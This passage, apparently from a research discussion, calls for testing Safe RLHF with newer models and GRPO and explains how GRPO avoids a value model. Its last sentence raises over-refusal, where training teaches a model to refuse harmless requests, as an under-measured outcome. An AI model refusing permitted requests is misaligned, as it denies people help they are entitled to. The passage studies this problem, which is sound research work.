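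Such a test should also use newer models and algorithms. None of the PPO comparisons here used a model more recent than Llama 2, from 2023, and none included group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and compares each score with the group's average, so it needs no value model. In a Safe RLHF set-up this would remove two of the six networks, but the model would still have to write new answers throughout training. For current chat models, which already refuse many harmful requests, the algorithms may differ mainly in how many harmless requests they teach the model to refuse, which the PPO experiments have barely measured.
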